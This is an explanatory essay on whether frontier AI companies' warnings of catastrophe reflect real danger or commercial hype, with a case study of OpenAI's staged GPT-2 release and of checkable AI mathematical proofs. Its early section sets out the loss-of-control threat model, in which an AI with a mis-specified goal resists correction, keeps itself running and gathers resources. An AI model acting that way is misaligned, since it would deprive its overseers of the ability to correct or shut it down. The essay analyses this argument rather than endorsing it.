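# Are AI companies building something dangerous or overhyping it? How to tell the difference

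## The two accounts and what each one predicts

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, have said for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some of their executives and staff include human extinction among the possible outcomes. Many critics think these warnings are advertising. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%.

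Coxon's post drew 142 million views in about a day and a half, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*. VandeHei and Allen also write that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed the technology up, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing.

According to the danger account, frontier AI companies are building systems that can cause catastrophic harm or soon will be able to. According to the hype account, claims that AI is very powerful or dangerous go beyond the evidence and serve the companies' commercial interests.

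### The danger account

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might do catastrophic harm. People might misuse it or have an accident with it, for instance if a chatbot lowers the skill an attacker needs to make a biological weapon. Or AI systems might act against their operators' wishes in a way nobody can stop or correct, which is called "loss of control". Coxon and Hubinger were talking mainly about loss of control.

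The argument for that second route goes back decades, and its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument starts with the difficulty of specifying what people want. A developer who gets the specification slightly wrong may build a system that pursues something else. Whatever the system pursues, it will be helped by staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its objective unchanged. If AI also becomes good at designing better AI, capability could climb quickly. By the time people noticed the mismatch and tried to fix it, the system would have a reason to resist the fix and would be better than they were at achieving its goals.

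The journalist Richard Seymour objects to this argument's use of the word "goal". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers ascribe goals to it because doing so predicts its output, he argues, but then mistakenly treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. A defender of the argument can accept most of this, since a thermostat heats the house whether or not it has goals. Likewise, if a system's output regularly tends toward keeping itself running, and the system has tools to act with, its operators have a problem however philosophers describe the cause. The disagreement is therefore about whether real systems behave this way, which observation can answer better than an analysis of the word "goal".

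One reason to believe the people who warn about AI is that they see the technology first. VandeHei and Allen point out that the big companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public gets them, and with early training data on later models months ahead. The ordinary user who finds AI a slightly better search engine and the engineer who finds it frightening may both be describing their experience accurately. VandeHei and Allen also describe Anthropic staff who spend nights and weekends discussing doom with fellow obsessives, which can also frighten people. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote during the September dispute that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Newport quotes his post with some horror in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*.

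Many AI researchers outside the companies are also alarmed. The essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn the public about extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. The survey can't establish that the danger is real, since a whole profession can be wrong, but most respondents had no product to sell.

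Believers answer the obvious objection, that nobody who thought AI was this dangerous would build it, by arguing that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will get there first. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of the Jacobin essay, summarizes their answer as "The risk is the justification". This belief is very convenient for developers, and it might also be correct.

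### Three versions of the hype account

"It's all hype" covers at least three claims about how talk of danger helps AI companies. It may sell the product, distract the public from harms AI is already causing, or help the companies shape regulation to keep competitors out, which is known as regulatory capture. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

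Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful version of the sales argument. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that AI is hugely expensive, its business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people use the technology throughout their work and private lives. To justify their valuations, companies have to sell something that seems immensely powerful, and no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end the species. Customers would assume that such a technology can also handle everyday work. He writes that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real. Seymour's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, in The New Republic, makes a similar case, noting that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then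 take in tens of billions of dollars. Seymour adds that such claims haven't hurt market valuations, and cites a figure of $965 billion for Anthropic.

Critics call this criti-hype. The term comes from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that an app will rewire every child's brain, for example, has accepted and repeated the maker's boast that the app is powerful enough to do it. Vinsel discussed the idea on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, whose makers admitted in the introduction that they were often fond of the genre. Seymour's essay extends the word to people inside the companies who criticise the technology they make. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the salesmanship back to the field's name, writing that John McCarthy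 and his co-authors chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a 1950s grant proposal because they needed something that would appeal to funders.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that there is no evidence that talk of AI's dangers brings in money. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. But they think ChatGPT explains both, because a startling product drew in investors and the rush of development that followed gave people more to worry about. They assessed the arguments philosophically and didn't measure investors' motives. Nobody they cite did either, so the link is unproven but not ruled out. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

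The sales version also explains some warnings poorly, because customers want AI that is both powerful and obedient. A warning that a model is brilliant at finding security flaws advertises something a customer might pay for, but a warning that the developers don't know how to make the next model obey advertises a defect. Hubinger gave the second kind of warning when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Serazio's mechanism can still operate in such cases, because an audience may hear only the word "superintelligence", but it is less likely to.

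Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a good case for the distraction version in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. He begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to delay regulation by calling for more research and manufacturing doubt. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, always played down its dangers. AI executives play theirs up, and Kayser-Bril thinks this is a new and cleverer defence. Before 2023, he says, official documents on AI risk (he cites American ones from 2016 and European ones from 2021) never listed the collapse of society. Lawmakers were busy with discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Then open letters about extinction appeared. By September 2023 Ursula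 von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of one of them and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

These events happened in sequence, but Kayser-Bril has no document showing that one caused the next. He says a secret meeting is less likely than executives noticing that a story worked. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of distraction from present harms up to 2024. Public interest in those harms had held steady or grown. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

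Both sides cite the contrast between AI companies, which proclaim the danger of their products, and the tobacco and nuclear industries, which played it down. Kayser-Bril sees this contrast as a sign of cunning. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in dangerous industries typically minimise risk, and they doubt that a company would choose to exaggerate it, since frightened voters and officials tend to produce more regulation. On its face, the history supports their view, because the profit motive doesn't usually lead an industry to proclaim danger. But the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies are selling the intelligence that might make AI dangerous, whereas nobody bought cigarettes because they were lethal. Weapons makers would be a closer match, since they advertise what their products can destroy, though they don't advertise that those products might harm the buyer.

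Alexander considers the capture version the most popular of the three. In this version, if only a few trusted companies can handle such a dangerous product, the law will end up banning everyone else. El Louadi (2025) makes the academic case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety. Bode argues more bluntly in *Selling You The End Of The World* that doomsday stories scare lawmakers into passing terrible laws that free the companies from oversight. These two complaints differ somewhat, since one is about rules that burden rivals and the other is about having no real rules at all. We can decide between them only by looking at what companies have asked governments for.

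Talking about danger worked poorly as a strategy for AI companies in September. VandeHei and Allen report that within about a day of Coxon's resignation, a Democratic senator accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. The companies were panicking about losing control of the politics. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) rejects the extinction story outright but thinks it may help the movement against the industry. This doesn't rule out a plot that worked for some years and then backfired, but it counts against the idea that frightening people is a safe way for an AI company to get what it wants.

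### Truth and motive

Whether a warning is true and why somebody gave it are separate questions, but much of the public argument confuses them. Each has at least two answers, which gives four combinations, and serious people hold views close to each combination.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or greatly exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker is sincere** | Alexander: company leaders held these fears before they had companies, and independent experts share them | Seymour: people like Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and they are wrong |
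| **The speaker is cynical** | Ruthless companies trade on a hazard that does exist | Kayser-Bril and Bode: executives use a fantasy to escape regulation |

The lower left corner, where AI companies have a commercial reason to talk about danger and the danger is also real, gets the least attention. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes closest, arguing that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe and that ruthless private companies should not be in charge of it.

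The best critics of the industry have ended up in the upper right corner. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations ordinary people can't understand, and did it so successfully "that they now seem to believe this myth themselves". This can happen without anyone lying if investors give money to people with grand beliefs, because the people who rise to the top of the industry are then those whose honest convictions happen to make a good pitch.

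Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk from superintelligence with other people worried about it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. The debate is strong evidence that he didn't invent the fear to sell Claude, but it is very weak evidence that the fear is correct, because people often hold mistaken beliefs for thirteen years. Likewise, proof that the warnings raised Anthropic's valuation wouldn't change how large the danger is.

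People within a company may also have different motives for supporting the same warning. A researcher may believe all of it, while an executive approves it because it will appeal to investors.

A third position rejects the assumption, which the two main accounts tend to share, that a sufficiently powerful AI would transform or destroy society more or less by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of the technology, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of organisations. The three authors place many AI executives high on the first measure and low on the second, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think that slowing the models down is the main way to keep people safe. The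 opposite corner holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. People in the "missing quadrant" take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and the three authors have founded a research organisation to fill it.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials, which take years, will delay those cures, and stops there. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but then ask how to make them faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, want to measure how far it can automate AI research, and favour many defences against its risks, with the most emphasis on making society resilient. Two of them set out the underlying idea in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also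 counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Their position also makes predictions. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work, where expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for them. A spectacular result on a checkable task would therefore neither surprise them nor convince them that catastrophe was near. El Louadi's case against the danger account is more vulnerable to new evidence, because it rests heavily on the claim that nobody had observed an AI system improving itself in a sustained way. Its evidence stops in November 2025, and the field moves fast enough that the argument needs regular updating.

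### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

Present evidence can't settle some of this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other. But the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree on what the technology can do today but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are an odd sample, and critics who say that companies exaggerate what today's models can do are arguing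 about current facts. Still, while evidence about existing systems can show whether the companies have described them truthfully, using it to judge the risk of extinction also requires a forecast.

Within that limit there is a standard way to ask how much a piece of evidence is worth. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one account is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. To update, multiply:

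new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the arithmetic, suppose the danger account and the hype account disagree only about whether a given model has the dangerous ability its maker claims, and that someone starts at even odds between them. The company's chief executive then warns in an interview that the model is dangerous. The chance of such an interview is perhaps 90% if the ability is real, and perhaps also 90% if the company is exaggerating to attract investors. The ratio of those chances is 1, so neither this interview nor ten more like it would change the odds.

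Now suppose an evaluator outside the company, such as the California research group METR or the UK AI Security Institute, tests the model and finds the ability. Say this result has a 60% chance if the claim is true, because tests are difficult and sometimes miss things, and a 10% chance if it is false. The result is then 6 times as likely if the claim is true, so even odds become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. A firmer sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 10 that the claim is true moves to 6 to 10, or about 38%, and can reasonably still doubt it, though less than before.

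With the same numbers, a failure to find the ability has a 40% chance if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The ratio is then 4 to 9, and someone at even odds falls to about 31%. If one result of a test would raise a person's confidence, the opposite result has to lower it, and people on both sides of this argument forget that. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent tests that each have a ratio of 6 give a combined ratio of 36, but two newspaper stories about the same test leave the ratio at 6.

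The numbers are invented, and in real cases people will argue about them. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if the view they reject were true. It also supports part of the hype account. If a company gains by sounding dangerous whatever the facts are, its warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and outsiders should mostly ignore them. They should then look for better evidence rather than conclude that the warnings are false.

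Economists call a message "cheap talk" when people can send it at no loss to themselves, whether or not they believe it. A costly signal is an act that someone who didn't believe the claim would be unlikely to take, because of what they would lose. Suppose that half of all executives who thought a model dangerous would refuse to sell it, and that only one in twenty of those who thought it safe would do so. A refusal would then be evidence of sincere belief, because it would be 10 times as likely from an executive who thought the model dangerous as from one who thought it safe. Coxon's resignation, which Alexander says probably cost him millions of dollars in shares, is a costly signal, unlike an interview.

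The strength of a costly signal depends on how much the company loses after counting what it gains. A company that withholds a product and gets a month of awed press coverage may have lost little overall, and one that asks for a strict law it expects to fail gives up nothing. A costly signal is also direct evidence only of what the sender believes, and that belief is evidence about the world only to the extent that the sender was in a position to know. An engineer who has worked with an unreleased model is in a position to know what that model can do, but is guessing about 2035 like everyone else.

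### Where the predictions differ

The useful places to look are those where the two accounts lead an observer to expect different things.

| What to look at | If the danger account is right | If the hype account is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Company conduct** | | |
| Outside access | Companies let evaluators test their models and publish unwelcome results | Access is narrow, and outsiders see demonstrations they can't check |
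| Errors in the companies' own reports | Errors fall in both directions, or understate what the systems can do | Errors mostly overstate what the systems can do |
| Response to costly rules | Companies accept rules that slow or burden themselves | Companies praise voluntary rules, or rules that burden rivals, and fight the rest |
| **The systems** | | |
| Replication by outsiders | Independent teams get the same result | The result shrinks or disappears when others try |
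| Unplanned incidents | Models cause trouble that nobody staged, some of it embarrassing to the maker | Alarming behaviour stays inside scenarios designed to produce it |
| **Third parties** | | |
| Governments | Agencies with their own information take steps that cost them something | Officials repeat the companies' claims and add no evidence |
| Rivals | Competitors with a reason to scoff find the same abilities | Competitors match the talk, or show that older and cheaper models do as well |
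| Victims | People with no stake in AI's reputation report harm | The only source for the harm is the company that announced it |

The rows about conduct are mainly evidence of a company's motives, while those about the systems help more in judging whether its claims are true. The row on errors is hard to interpret, because a company that understates what its model can do doesn't fit the hype account but may be behaving as the tobacco companies did. That would put it in the lower left corner of the grid, where the danger is real and the speaker is untrustworthy. Refusing a costly rule is also ambiguous, since a sincere developer has a reason to refuse if it thinks careless rivals will overtake it.

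Victims are the most reliable third parties, because someone whose network an AI model has broken into gains nothing by exaggerating the model's abilities. A rival company's agreement that a model is powerful is weaker evidence than its debunking would be, because every AI company profits when the public thinks AI is powerful. An intelligence agency that has run its own tests is a separate source, but a politician who quotes an open letter, as von der Leyen did, adds no evidence to it.

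Most of the cases that can test these predictions involve Anthropic, which warns and discloses more than its competitors and so gives outsiders more claims to check and more material to check them with. A company that says little leaves few errors for others to find, and its silence is consistent with either a safe product or a dangerous one. Anthropic is also the company most likely both to be sincerely afraid and to benefit commercially from sounding afraid, given Amodei's history and a brand built on caution. Findings about its candour are therefore weak evidence of how candid OpenAI or Google is, but what researchers learn about its models' capabilities is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the leading companies train broadly similar systems by broadly similar methods.

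## GPT-2 (2019): a language model withheld over fears of misuse

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that it knew of no earlier case in which a major research organisation had cited safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. The announcement's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later left to found Anthropic.

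OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more, one predicted word at a time. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reproduces an example in which the prompt describes scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a valley with a natural fountain. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that at the time this was "completely wacky stuff". Such output is unremarkable now.

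The model was also unreliable. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It could answer questions, summarise and translate without special training, but much less well than systems built for those tasks.

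In the announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called this "an experiment", wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. The description of GPT-2 as too dangerous to release came from press coverage, including a Wired headline about a text generator "Too Dangerous to Make Public", and not from the announcement.

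### Nine months of tests

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the average credibility score that readers in a Cornell University study gave the fake news it generated.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
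|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | 6.91 |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. In their first experiment, they gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story on North Korea, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reports in its methods appendix that the first stage used 125 people for each text, recruited online. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real one. Because a person had chosen the best samples, the experiment was closer to a propagandist using GPT-2 as an assistant than to fully automated propaganda.

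The scores in the table come from a second experiment, which removed the human selection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, adds that many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. That was reasonable once the August version was public, but it would have been a weaker argument in August, when the increase was more than three times as large.

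OpenAI built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more. An adversary could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%.

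Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each copy produced propaganda for its ideology. OpenAI monitored public forums where disinformation and hate groups gather, and found people discussing misuse but no one carrying it out. Most of these people understood little about the technology, and by mid-May fewer of them were discussing it. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest it was worried about. They acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a competent criminal group.

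In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many machine-learning researchers had already formed their views in February. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet, according to an article by James Vincent of The Verge that the blogger JL (2019) reposted. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

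OpenAI's handling of the press gave these critics their best evidence. It briefed selected journalists under an embargo so that the stories all appeared on the same day. The Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew had. If OpenAI was seeking hype, we would expect it to restrict access in this way.

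Critics also objected on substance. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that writing quality rarely holds a disinformation campaign back, since much of the text is copied from other stories. He added that spam filters look at the sender's address and recent activity, among other things, as well as the prose. Anandkumar pointed out that a government running a propaganda operation could afford to rebuild GPT-2 but most academics could not, so the restriction fell on the wrong people.

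Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, wrote in an essay that appeared on Zeus News that OpenAI's staff might have been sincerely worried, but that GPT-2 was mainstream work which any of dozens of laboratories could have produced within a month or two. He was right that the method was mainstream, but he underestimated the delay. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model. The computing would have cost only $25,000 to $50,000, but several groups that could have published such a model chose to wait.

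OpenAI defended its decision as practice for handling more capable models. Miles Brundage, a research scientist there, told Vincent that the company had meant to warn about a class of increasingly capable text generators and "should have been more precise" about the difference between that class and GPT-2. He also noted that publishing a model can't be undone. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark argued that people who one day build far more powerful AI will need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody has to create those examples if none exist.

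A company under attack might say this whatever its motives. Shevlane's interviews are more informative, although they also took place afterwards. The senior employee recalled that colleagues had worried before the 2018 American midterm elections about what the model could do. He also said that withholding it was partly "a symbolic thing", and that publication habits had to start changing while this would still "seem like a big joke", because in five years it would matter. In January 2019 a Google post mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting application. The employee remembered thinking "We should try and frame this" as OpenAI's staff saw that others would soon discuss the subject.

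The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, but the interviews suggest that it wanted the attention mainly to promote a new norm. OpenAI's 2018 charter supports this reading, since it had already said that safety concerns would reduce what the laboratory published. There is less evidence of a sales motive in February 2019, when OpenAI had no text generator on the market. However, the announcement ended by telling readers that OpenAI was hiring, and by August MIT Technology Review was describing it as a for-profit. Shevlane notes that even with perfect motives, a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it new, which rivals will see as a bid for scientific credit.

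OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 had some effect on other developers. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released its own fake-news model, Grover, in stages, though the institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator through a website before publishing the model, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

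### Did OpenAI cry wolf?

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), recalled that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it wasn't sure how the model would affect society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote. In the same sentence he credited the worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. A BBC article published that week, and reposted as QOSHE's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), quoted only the word "misplaced". It used GPT-2 to cast doubt on Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws, and pointed out that Amodei had been involved both times.

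Altman competes with Anthropic and has accused it of "fear-based marketing", so he is not a neutral judge. Not all of his former colleagues share his view. In 2025 OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "a level of caution disproportionate to" the apparent power of such systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had left by then, publicly accused the company of rewriting its history. The Decoder summarises his argument that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment and that the caution suited what people knew at the time.

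How much the episode should reduce trust in the people who raised the alarm depends on how confident they were. To use invented numbers, suppose a careful forecaster would have given serious misuse of GPT-2 a 30% chance, while a habitual alarmist's warnings come true 5% of the time. The chance of seeing no serious misuse is then 70% if OpenAI's staff were careful and 95% if they were alarmists. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that they were careful at about 42%, a small drop. If the careful forecaster had put misuse at 90%, the same outcome would cut that figure to under 10%. OpenAI's announcement was much closer to the hedged kind of warning, though readers who saw only the headlines would naturally think it was the confident kind.

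A precaution can also be sensible even if the harm never comes, as with a seat belt on an uneventful drive. OpenAI could release the model later but could never take it back, so waiting a few months let it learn more while giving up little. But Vanya Cohen, who rebuilt GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Defenders of the delay can't claim that it prevented a disaster. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and Altman, looking back in 2026, called the worry misplaced.

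OpenAI was mostly right about what GPT-2 could do. Readers found the text credible, and outsiders who rebuilt the model got similar systems. But OpenAI wrongly predicted what people would do with it. That is a reason to discount Amodei and Clark's later predictions of misuse, but much less of a reason to doubt their companies' measurements of what a model can do. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that a system of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train from scratch by 2024. The failure of such a weak system to cause harm doesn't show that the strongest models of 2026 are harmless. The same caution applies to Altman's lesson about iterative deployment. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, told Fortune that this approach works best when each release differs only slightly from the last.

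Machine-written falsehoods were eventually mass-produced, a few years later than predicted. Solaiman and colleagues had expected a simple public interface to open the technology to unskilled users, and ChatGPT provided one in November 2022. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,000 sites publishing AI-generated news with little or no human oversight. The effect on what people believe is less clear. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models, and that the models did not appear to have won them a meaningfully larger audience. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its product did little damage, and today's models write far better than those of 2024. Still, the finding fits Rao's 2019 objection that propagandists already had plenty of text but lacked readers.

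## Mathematical results (2025 to 2026): claims that outsiders could check

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was largely a forecast of what other people would do with the model, and it took years to test. A mathematical claim is easier to judge because a competent reader can check whether a proof is valid without knowing why anyone published it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made one mathematical claim that was discredited over a weekend and several that outsiders confirmed.

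### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,103 of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, along with any published solutions Bloom knows of. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, made this sound much bigger. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

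Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports that Bloom soon called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper with the solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing." By the morning of Monday 20 October, Weil had deleted his post and OpenAI employees who had amplified it had apologised, according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025).

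This was hype, and it overstated what the model had done, as the hype account predicts. It was probably not a planned deception, since the owner of the website was bound to notice. But commercial pressure can make people especially careless about good news. The Decoder points out that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". The model really could search a scattered literature, and Bloom thought this impressive enough without the embellishment.

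Seven months later, in May, OpenAI announced that a new model had settled an Erdős problem that really was open. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that as dots are added to a flat sheet, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. The model proved him wrong. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have accepted from human authors. Bloom, who helped write a companion paper, called the original proof "completely valid" but added that it had since improved significantly, according to *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, a forum summary of the Guardian's report. The October episode was a good reason to wait for Bloom's opinion before believing OpenAI, but it did not show that AI couldn't do mathematics.

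### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof by reading it. This is slow, and experts can miss mistakes in a long argument. An author can instead write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, stating the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in code. A program then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or financial interests, and anybody can run the program, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

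People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the announced claim. Suppose a company claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open conjecture. If its code mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number, the theorem becomes trivial, because any even number is the sum of two odd ones. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved.

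A milder version of this happened with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI submitted a formal proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and a committee of five outside experts examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

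An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom. A tool called Comparator guards against this by checking that a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers and weather forecasters use them routinely. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity, or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

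On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. As it shrinks, it speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite. The proof shows that the equations break down, but it has no immediate practical use because real fluids consist of molecules and can't behave this way.

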